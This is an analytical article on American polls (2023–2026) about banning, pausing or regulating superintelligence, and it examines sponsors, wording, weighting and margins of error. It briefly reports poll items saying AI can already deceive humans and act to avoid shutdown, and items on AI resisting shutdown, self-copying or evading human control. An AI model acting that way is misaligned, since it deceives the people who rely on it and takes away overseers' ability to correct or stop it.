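# Public opinion polls on banning or limiting advanced AI

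## Who runs these polls and how they produce a number

Since 2023 pollsters have asked people, most of them Americans, whether governments should restrict artificial intelligence beyond a certain level of ability. The questions are usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks, though some questionnaires use "superhuman" or "smarter-than-human" AI instead and set different thresholds. None of these systems exists yet, so a rule against building them would be a preemptive limit. Because respondents have no experience with such systems, they rely on the question's wording for much of what they would already know in a poll about taxes or schools.

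### Four policies under one headline

News reports about public support for "stopping" AI conflate four different policies. A slowdown lets companies keep building at a reduced pace, usually under heavier rules. A pause temporarily halts some kinds of work. A conditional ban makes building illegal until a condition is met, usually proof or scientific agreement that the system is safe. A permanent ban has no such condition. Someone who wants slower development may still think a ban is foolish, and supporting a ban until safety is proved means accepting that companies may build superintelligence one day.

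The labels in these polls do not reliably show which policy respondents are choosing. The "Ban" option in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) is a conditional ban that would outlaw more powerful systems only "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) would end once there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support. A pause that ends only on proof of safety can amount to the same thing, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes one. Unusually, that survey also has a separate answer for people who think superhuman AI should never be developed, which 30% chose.

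### The sponsors and their aims

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, and launched it in August 2023 with a poll. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* gives the institute's "core mission" as demonstrating that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI" and is looking for regulation. AIPI also aimed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". These openly stated aims are a plain conflict of interest for a pollster.

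YouGov, a commercial polling company, ran the early surveys for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). It questioned 1,001 voters in July 2023 and another 1,118 that September for AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. AIPI later did the fieldwork itself. By January 2026 it was surveying 2,830 likely voters in selected House districts for its *New Polling* (2026), in which an officer of the AI Policy Network called the results "our polling". The network is an advocacy and lobbying non-profit that Colson also runs, according to AIPI, which now describes itself as an independent research organisation.

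The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It hired Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, to survey 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. A second poll, of 1,004 likely voters, followed in February 2026. FLI published the results in *New Poll* (2026) to support its Pro-Human AI Declaration. Respondents had rated principles from the declaration itself.

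Other pollsters have no declared stake in a ban. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens under its own name in spring 2026. The Associated Press runs polls jointly with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, including AP-NORC (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) has polled Americans on AI, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 people about it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers regulation, data centres and the effects people expect from AI, but has no question about banning superintelligence. Readers who want figures on a ban therefore have to rely heavily on organisations that want limits of some kind.

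A sponsor influences a poll mostly by choosing the questions, their wording and whether to publish the results, so the percentages can still be accurate. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that financial and other interests can lead to cherry-picking. AIPI promised at its launch to advocate guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security rules for AI that companies may still build, and its June 2026 poll found that voters preferred guardrails to a ban. AIPI would have hoped for this finding, though it may well be right.

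### From panel to toplines

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) bought respondents for its June 2026 survey through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take online surveys (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). YouGov also uses an opt-in panel. Annenberg instead uses a panel recruited by probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Such panels are slow and expensive to recruit, and Dreksler and colleagues found probability samples in only 18% of the 112 AI opinion studies whose recruitment they could classify. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel it did not name, and described all of them as "randomly selected". If that panel was opt-in, a random selection from it would represent the panel but not necessarily the public.

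The pollster then weights the answers, counting some more and others less until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports 1,007 respondents, of whom 55 (5%) were Hispanic and 185 (18%) were Black. AIPI weighted each group to 11%, so the average weight was about 2 for a Hispanic respondent and about 0.6 for a Black respondent. Individual weights can vary much more. YouGov's ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person's answers counted almost a hundred times as much as another's.

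Pollsters also try to catch people who click through without reading. FLI's February 2026 poll included questions about fictional politicians and policies, and both FLI and AIPI gave less weight to respondents who failed such checks. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about a candidate who did not exist. They also cite Pew research showing that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers that lean positive, which in a poll on AI limits means "support" and "agree".

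Polls also differ in how they describe the AI they ask about, so two polls can both report support for banning "advanced AI" while measuring opinion about quite different systems. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and gave six examples, from scientific discovery to improving its own capabilities. It added that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. FLI's February 2026 item used the word "superintelligence" without defining it. AIPI's proposed ban has a much lower threshold than either, since it would cover any system "more powerful than those currently in existence", which, taken literally, includes the next model from any leading laboratory.

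The format of the question matters as much as its subject, and AIPI had three formats in a single questionnaire in June 2026:

- Agree or disagree with a statement, such as that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.
- Support or oppose a proposal, after reading a short argument from each side.
- Choose between two described policies, or answer "not sure". This is a forced choice.

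Polls that ask whether respondents agree with a statement or support a single proposal don't show them a rival policy. A forced choice does, but the pollster writes both options. In one of FLI's pairs, the alternative to human control is that AI "should run with more independence because speed and scale matter", which few people outside the industry seem likely to pick. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gives respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy before they answer. Their answers are closer to considered judgements, but they reflect a better-informed public than the real one.

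Finally, the pollster publishes toplines, a document that gives each question's wording and the overall percentages. Toplines are worth checking because announcements can be inconsistent. AIPI's launch announcement puts the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in the subheading and 86% in the list of findings. Toplines also show how a pollster treats people without an opinion. Annenberg keeps "don't know" and refusals in the total, which slightly lowers every other percentage. Toplines do not always include the whole questionnaire, which matters because earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. YouGov, for example, left 55 questions out of its published results.

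### Why people agree with what they are told

Some people agree with a statement almost regardless of what it says, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than finding an objection, and respondents may assume that a pollster would not propose something unreasonable. Researchers usually test for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 70% of one half agree that a thing should be illegal and 50% of the other half agree that it should be legal, at least a fifth of the public would apparently agree with both.

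A question's wording has less effect on people who already have a settled opinion, as those who have argued about abortion for years do. Many people have no settled opinion on superintelligence, so they form one from what the question tells them, and a bare statement gives only one side. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warned of "pseudo-opinions" on this subject in April 2023. When it asked 2,444 American adults about a pause in AI research, in more neutral wording than YouGov's, 51% were in favour. YouGov had found 58–61%. The two samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

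A "not sure" option helps, and the campaign groups AIPI and FLI are better than academics at offering one. They do so routinely, whereas only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues analysed included a "don't know" option. In FLI's February 2026 poll, 24% chose "not sure" on the superintelligence question, compared with 14% on a requirement that operators be able to shut powerful systems down. But agreement always means more control in AIPI's three agree-or-disagree statements of June 2026 and in FLI's five on keeping humans in charge. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which can only push those totals up. The size of this effect is unknown because neither organisation reported a reversed version.

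### What the margin of error covers

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving a certain answer. If a pollster drew many such samples and took each result plus or minus its margin, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.98/√*n*.

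For FLI's 2,000 adults, this formula gives 2.2 points, the margin Bryson Gillette reported. The firm should have reported a larger margin because it weighted its sample. Weighting adds uncertainty because the result depends more on the people with large weights. For AIPI's 1,007 voters in June 2026, the formula gives 3.1 points, but AIPI reported 4.2. Working backwards, (0.98/0.042)² is about 544, so AIPI's weighted sample is as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people. AIPI's margin is larger than FLI's partly because it includes the effect of weighting and FLI's does not.

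YouGov published enough detail to check how it adjusted its margin of error for weighting. Its weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.809. By a standard approximation, this multiplies the variance of a result by 1 + 0.809², or 1.65, and the margin of error by the square root of that, 1.29. Without the adjustment, the margin for 1,099 people is 2.96 points. Multiplying by 1.29 gives 3.8, the figure YouGov reported.

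| Poll | Respondents | Simple margin | Reported margin | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | about 2,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | about 435 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 544 |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | 1,099 | 3.0 | 3.8 | about 665 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | about 790 |

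Margins of error are much larger for subgroups. AP-NORC reported a margin of 4.0 points for its full sample of 1,133 adults but 9.0 points for the 214 independents and others in it. For AIPI's 55 Hispanic respondents, the simple formula gives a margin of 13 points even before accounting for weighting.

Even when calculated correctly, a margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't cover the effect of a loaded question, which shifts all the answers together, and a larger sample doesn't remove that shift. It also doesn't cover bias from who joins a panel. The formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel lacks, and weighting can correct only for the traits the pollster weights on. Those traits don't usually include knowledge of AI, which is related to people's answers. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 72% of those who knew most about current AI wanted superhuman AI either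 never developed or developed only once shown to be safe, compared with 49% of those who knew least. A panel with too many of either group would give a skewed result even if its ages, races and votes matched the country's exactly.

### AIPI's validation study

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has one piece of evidence that its fieldwork is sound. In 2023 it commissioned YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with the same wording and target population. AIPI reported that the results "tracked closely across items" and concluded that its method gives estimates consistent with those of an established pollster.

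The comparison is a useful check on AIPI's sampling and weighting, because YouGov's results should have differed if AIPI's supplier had sent it unusual people or if its weighting had been careless. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison would miss any bias common to people who join such panels. It also can't test the effect of the wording, since both polls had to ask identical questions. AIPI's account doesn't include the number of questions or the size of the differences, so "closely" could mean one point or five. Repeating the ban questions on a probability panel, with half the respondents given a reversed statement, would be a much more demanding test.

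## Polls that ask whether superintelligence should be banned or held back

Between September 2023 and September 2026, four American polls asked directly about building superintelligence, and 58% to 69% of respondents took the restrictive side. The proposals ranged from regulation meant to prevent superintelligence to a prohibition that would lapse once scientists agreed it was safe, and one question didn't mention a law.

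Opinion was much more evenly divided on a related question in 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked 2,000 Americans about developing machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' catalogue *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 31% supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it.

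### Slowing, pausing and preventing AI in 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) first asked about the speed of AI development, in a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. AIPI announced that 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. AI Impacts' catalogue lists two questions on speed from that survey, and neither result matches the announcement. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On a question about both development and deployment, 72% wanted to slow down and 12% wanted to speed up. AIPI may have combined the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. If so, the error hardly matters, because few people wanted acceleration on either question.

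The lack of a middle option matters more. Both questions asked people to choose between slower and faster development, and AI Impacts lists no answer for keeping the present pace. When the polling firm Public First offered that option in March 2023, 39% chose it, 33% wanted AI to slow down and 11% wanted it to accelerate. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a similar pattern from another 2023 survey: 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Some of AIPI's 72% would probably have accepted the present pace if the question had offered it.

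Support also fell as the policy became stricter, even among the same 1,001 voters. Of these, 72% wanted AI slowed, 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, with 25% opposed. So at least 23% favoured a slowdown but did not support a legally enforced pause.

Other pollsters asked about a pause that spring because hundreds of experts had called for a six-month one. In early April, YouGov showed 20,810 people a message in favour of the pause, then asked for their view; 69% supported it and 13% opposed it. About a week later, YouGov asked 1,000 citizens a modified version of the question, and 58% were in support and 23% opposed. Rethink Priorities showed respondents messages from both sides before asking, and found 51% in support, 25% opposed and 20% neutral, while 4% didn't know.

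A ban on all AI research was unpopular. In Public First's March poll, 24% called it a good idea and 48% a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) drew on about 28 surveys from that year and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

In a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), conducted from 2 to 6 September 2023, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI*, an article on the game developer website 80 Level, reports that 16% disagreed and 21% were unsure. The goal has no end date or safety test, which on paper makes it stricter than most later proposals. But because it is a goal for regulation, a respondent could agree with it while imagining licences or inspections rather than a criminal ban. AIPI's release on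 the same survey, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, reports that 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted. Preventing superintelligence was therefore about as popular as restricting AI's power in general, and many voters may not have seen much difference between the two.

Public First polled on the subject again in 2024. Its report *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% said they had not known that this was a goal of the leading laboratories. But banning new AI research was one of only three policies in the survey that more people considered a bad idea than a good one. Most Americans seem to have been unenthusiastic about superintelligence but unwilling to stop AI research to prevent it.

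### The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey

Bryson Gillette ran the most detailed of these polls for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), surveying 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The poll asked about two levels of AI, describing each one first. Expert-level AI meant systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled specialists in many kinds of work. Examples included running a research project from start to finish, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist and carrying out a multi-year business plan. The description named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on it. Superhuman AI meant systems well beyond the best humans. Both descriptions ended with a short note on the controversy over building such systems.

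Respondents then rated 13 possible benefits as reasons to develop the two kinds of AI and 12 possible risks as reasons not to. For expert-level AI, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to go ahead, and 75% said the same of education and healthcare for people regardless of location or income. The highest-rated risk, at 64%, was that systems might pursue their goals in harmful ways. For superhuman AI, the two sides were almost level. Solving all major scientific challenges was seen as a good reason to build it by 67%, while potential human extinction and AI becoming impossible to control were seen as good reasons not to by 66% each.

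The two lists had different items, so the lower scores for superhuman AI don't necessarily mean that people see less benefit in it. For example, "curing diseases" became "ending disease, aging, and death", which some people may not want. Competition with other countries was on both lists and scored almost the same, 60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI.

Finally, respondents were asked whether and how each technology should be developed. Bryson Gillette sorted their answers into three groups. It called people "not bought in" if they wanted the technology never developed, or developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. It called people "bought in" if they wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. It called those in between "ambiguous".

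| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

The much-quoted 64% combines the two most common answers about superhuman AI. About a third of respondents said it should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe, and slightly fewer said it should never be developed. One passage in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) could be misread as saying that 64% wanted the conditional ban and others wanted a permanent one, because it puts the figure between the safety condition and the words "or should never be developed at all".

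In the table, the share answering "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, while the conditional and ambiguous positions were each 6 points lower. The share wanting ordinary or rapid development barely changed, from 17% to 16%. The more powerful system seems to have made cautious people more opposed without putting off many enthusiasts, although individual respondents may have shifted in ways that can't be seen in these totals.

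Most respondents (67%) thought someone would develop superhuman AI. Only 23% thought it would be prevented, whether by the government or by the limits of technology.

### How the same people supported a pause, regulation and no restrictions

Another part of the survey asked respondents how strongly they supported or opposed several approaches to advanced AI. It found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, about as many supported regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety was proved. The figure for superhuman AI was also 64%, but only by coincidence, because it came from a different question. The question about a pause covered advanced AI in general and had no separate answer for people who want the technology never developed.

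Respondents didn't have to choose between these approaches, so the percentages overlap. If 73% supported slow development and 64% supported a pause, at least 37% of the sample must have supported both, even though AI can't develop slowly while its development is paused. Those respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution, so their answers are poor evidence of which policy they would vote for.

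The same format explains why two results seem to conflict. FLI reported that only 5% of all adults wanted either kind of AI developed "as quickly as possible", yet 52% of AI and machine-learning workers supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% each of technology workers, daily AI users and people who scored low on a test of AI knowledge. Respondents could pick only one option when 5% chose the fastest. The other figures are for the most favourable groups, whose members could support both unrestricted development and several kinds of regulation. Many evidently supported both, because AI and machine-learning workers gave heavy regulation more support than any other approach.

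The low scorers allow a fairer comparison because their answers to both kinds of question are available. While 39% of them supported unrestricted development, only 23% wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 21% wanted this for expert-level AI. Letting people support several options at once, together with the different wording, raised support by 16 to 18 points.

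Bryson Gillette highlighted these groups in its commentary without giving a figure for all adults, but that figure can't be higher than 39%. The knowledge test divided the whole sample into high, moderate and low scorers, and only the low scorers, at 39%, were on the list of groups most likely to support unrestricted development.

### Does knowing more about AI make people more cautious?

Bryson Gillette measured people's knowledge of AI by asking which of 16 things it could already do. High scorers, with 12 or more correct answers, made up 24% of the sample. Moderate scorers, with 8 to 11, made up 61%, and low scorers made up 15%. Higher scorers were more cautious about both kinds of AI.

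| Position | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI: never, or only once safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Superhuman AI: ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Superhuman AI: normal processes or as quickly as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Expert-level AI: never, or only once safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |

This result is welcome to campaigners because it suggests that opposition to superhuman AI doesn't come from ignorance, but the test's content weakens that reading. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI could already deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down, and fewer than half got either one right. People who had followed the news about AI's dangers had an advantage, and they were probably more cautious to begin with.

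People's own estimates of their knowledge show the opposite pattern. Among those who wanted superhuman AI developed normally or as fast as possible, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools every day. Among those who wanted it stopped or held back, 55% said they had no knowledge or only a basic understanding, and 27% had never used an AI tool. Depending on the measure, the same survey supports both the claim that informed people want limits and the claim that they don't. Both measures are doubtful. People can overrate themselves, and those who work in the industry have jobs that depend on it, while the test has the flaw described above. A test limited to uncontroversial facts about how AI works would give a better answer.

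### The 2026 polls

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) polled 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. It asked whether they agreed that the development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there was "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public support". FLI's topline results show that 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure, 7% somewhat disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. The figures total 102% because of rounding.

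Before reaching this statement, respondents had chosen between two views on AI six times, and most of these choices set human control or accountability against speed and light regulation. They had also rated two statements about keeping humans in control. This statement appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". All of this would encourage agreement, in addition to people's usual tendency to agree with any statement.

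Even so, the superintelligence item drew the least agreement of the five under that heading. The Future of Life Institute reported 85% agreement that humans should be able to override AI systems, 83% that operators must be able to shut down powerful ones, and 76% that AI must not be designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. People's tendency to agree with survey statements presumably affected these items too. Agreement on superintelligence was lower mainly because more people were unsure, and some of them may not have known what the word meant.

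Opposition is probably also larger than the 9% who disagreed. In autumn 2025, respondents who thought a prohibition went too far could choose milder positions, and 32% chose either an ambiguous position or one in favour of normal or rapid development. In February 2026, people with the same views could only disagree, say "not sure" or agree despite their reservations. People who wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence had no separate option either, and most of them probably agreed.

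Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again at the end of September 2026, in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. The survey defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it.

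The 58% may include people who oppose a company's plans but would not vote for a ban, and people who would accept superintelligence from a government laboratory. The other 42% covers everyone who did not state opposition, including the undecided, so it does not measure support.

Two other polls from that month gave different impressions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. CBS News asked about AI in general, which most people value more than a hypothetical superintelligence, so its result doesn't contradict Bryson Gillette's.

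### Which differences reflect a change of opinion

| Poll | Sample | Restrictive position | Took it | Opposed it | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once safe | 64% | 16% | 20% |
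| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligence | 58% | – | 42%, including any supporters |

Each poll in the table used a different question, so there is no good reason to believe that the apparent rise in support for limits until early 2026, or the 11-point drop after it, is real. The rise from 64% to 69% is also within the two polls' combined margin of error.

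The 2023 polls on pausing AI come closest to repeating the same question, which is needed to measure a trend. AI Impacts lists YouGov's results on a six-month pause for April, June and August of that year. Support was 58%, 56% and 58%, and opposition was 23%, 20% and 19%. Opinion barely moved in those months, despite heavy news coverage of AI. There is some sign of growing caution over a longer period. The share of Americans who agreed that AI requires careful management rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in early 2023, although the later figure comes from partial results that may not be representative. People can also agree that AI requires careful management without supporting a ban.

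Wording can easily account for the differences in the table. In April 2023, YouGov asked two questions about a pause, about a week apart, and found 69% support on the first and 58% on the second. That 11-point gap equals the gap between the highest and lowest ban results across three years. The main known difference between the two pause questions is that respondents read a message in favour of a pause before answering the first.

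FLI's 2025 survey provides the best evidence on how definitions affect answers, because the same people answered about both expert-level and superhuman AI. Describing the system as superhuman raised the share who wanted it stopped or held back from 57% to 64%, and the share who wanted it never built from 17% to 30%. Polls are therefore likely to find more support for a permanent ban if they describe a more powerful system. The description makes less difference to support for a conditional ban, which in this survey was higher for the weaker system.

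The effect of who was polled is harder to isolate. The four samples consisted of voters, adults, likely voters and registered voters, and no pollster asked two of these groups the same ban question. Differences within a sample can be large, such as the 23 points between high and low scorers in 2025, but they would affect the overall result only if one poll reached many more of those people than another. All four samples were American, so their percentages don't show what people in Britain or anywhere else think.

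## How answers change when a ban competes with safety rules, a slowdown or a treaty

Support for a ban on advanced AI depends heavily on the alternative. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory guardrails to the same ban by 66% to 21%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

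### Why 82%, 63% and 21% are compatible

The 82% agreed with a stand-alone statement, which mentions no law, penalty or rival policy. The other two results come from forced choices between these options:

- No regulation: AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and responsibility for illegal activity would fall entirely on users.
- Ban: building anything "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal until research had proved it safe.
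- Guardrails: companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI "evading human control".

The guardrails option offers much of what the 82% wanted. Someone who thinks companies must be able to control smarter-than-human AI could reasonably pick a rule requiring models to stay under human control and see no need for a ban. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that control, and the question left this out. AIPI's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of these options mentions slower innovation, higher costs or competition with China, though other questions in the survey do.

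The ban also covers systems nowhere near superintelligence, so it is far broader than the statement. Voters could reject it and still want superintelligence banned. No option combined guardrails for ordinary AI with a ban on superintelligence, so people who wanted both had to give up one. AIPI would have had to offer a choice between guardrails alone and guardrails plus a superintelligence ban to find out how many people wanted both.

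If the same people answered both questions, about 42% of voters switched sides when guardrails became available. They probably were the same people, because the toplines give a smaller sample size for questions that only some respondents saw, such as the 823 who reported their 2024 vote, and give no such figure for the forced choices. However, the AI Policy Institute also says it used "split-sample experiments", which show different wordings to different respondents, for several topics, and it doesn't list the questions involved. If it split the sample at random here, the totals would still be comparable, but they wouldn't show whether individuals switched sides.

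If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation and then guardrails over the ban. These people need not have changed their minds, since anyone who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last would answer this way. A rough calculation suggests that this ranking is common. When the alternative was guardrails, 21% chose the ban and, in a separate question, 8% chose no regulation. If those two groups kept their preferences when choosing between a ban and no regulation, everyone else added 42 points to the ban and 9 to no regulation, a ratio of more than four to one.

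AIPI interprets support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". This fits the figures, although the 21% who chose the ban over guardrails evidently wanted more than to avoid unregulated AI.

The ban also divided the parties more than AIPI's report suggests. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. The report gives the widest partisan gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls. The gap on the ban fell to 8 points when guardrails were offered, because they drew most people in both parties away from the ban.

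Some safety rules are close to a conditional ban. AIPI asked voters to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal government review before advanced models could be widely released, after mentioning a comparison with the review of new drugs. Voters preferred the review by 68% to 20%. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, so a similar review of AI would prohibit release until the government was satisfied, but unlike the ban, it would still let companies build the model. AIPI didn't say whether its proposed review could block a release.

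### The same test on data centres

AIPI repeated the experiment with a more familiar subject, new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative included AI guardrails, support for keeping them out fell to 38% and support for allowing them rose to 47%. AIPI notes that it worded the data-centre ban identically in both questions.

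| Share choosing the ban | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI, against no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| More powerful AI, against guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Local data centres, against no AI-specific rules | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Local data centres, against guardrails | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |

Offering guardrails as part of the alternative reduced support for the AI ban by 42 points, but reduced support for the data-centre ban by only 19. This is likely in part because the guardrails didn't address many local objections. They covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not noise, water or electricity bills. Even when the data centres came with guardrails, Democrats were evenly divided on the ban, with 44% on each side.

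### Slowing AI and stopping it

A slowdown is another alternative to a ban, and pollsters with no stake in the outcome have asked about it more often. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it, and most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That fear is one of the main arguments for a ban, but evidently many people who share it still want development to continue.

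Most other polls asked only what people thought of AI's current pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said in February that it was too fast. In a May YouGov poll, 71% said so, including 79% of people aged 65 and over, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September, and 64% gave the same answer, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

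| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The AIMS and Pew surveys had similar answer options, so the 14-point rise probably reflects some real growth in concern, though the wording and samples differed. Almost the same share said "too fast" in the Pew and AP-NORC surveys, even though 16% were unsure in Pew's and almost everyone in AP-NORC's chose one of the three main answers. When undecided people have to choose, they may mostly say that the pace is about right or too slow.

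People can say AI is developing "too fast" without favoring any particular remedy. Many of the voters who wanted AI slowed in AIPI's first poll did not support a legally enforced pause. "AI" also covers far more than superintelligence. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He could think AI is moving too fast without having any opinion on superintelligence, and banning superintelligence wouldn't necessarily save his job.

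People differ on how much they want AI to be regulated. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 48% wanted much more regulation and 27% wanted somewhat more. If that sample is comparable with YouGov's in May, at least 23% of Americans think AI is moving too fast but don't want much more regulation, let alone a ban. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

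### When going slower means losing ground to China

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would catch up or pull ahead, and President Trump has cited this in opposing a slowdown. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to manage potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. This sample is more reliable than most because Fox drew it at random from a national voter file and interviewed most people by telephone.

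The headline overstates the result, because "careful" development needn't be slow and isn't a halt. The careful option also didn't mention that the United States might fall behind, so voters could choose it while assuming the country would keep its lead.

Gallup asked more directly about the trade-off between safety rules and speed in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead. Gallup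 didn't ask which they would give up if they couldn't have both.

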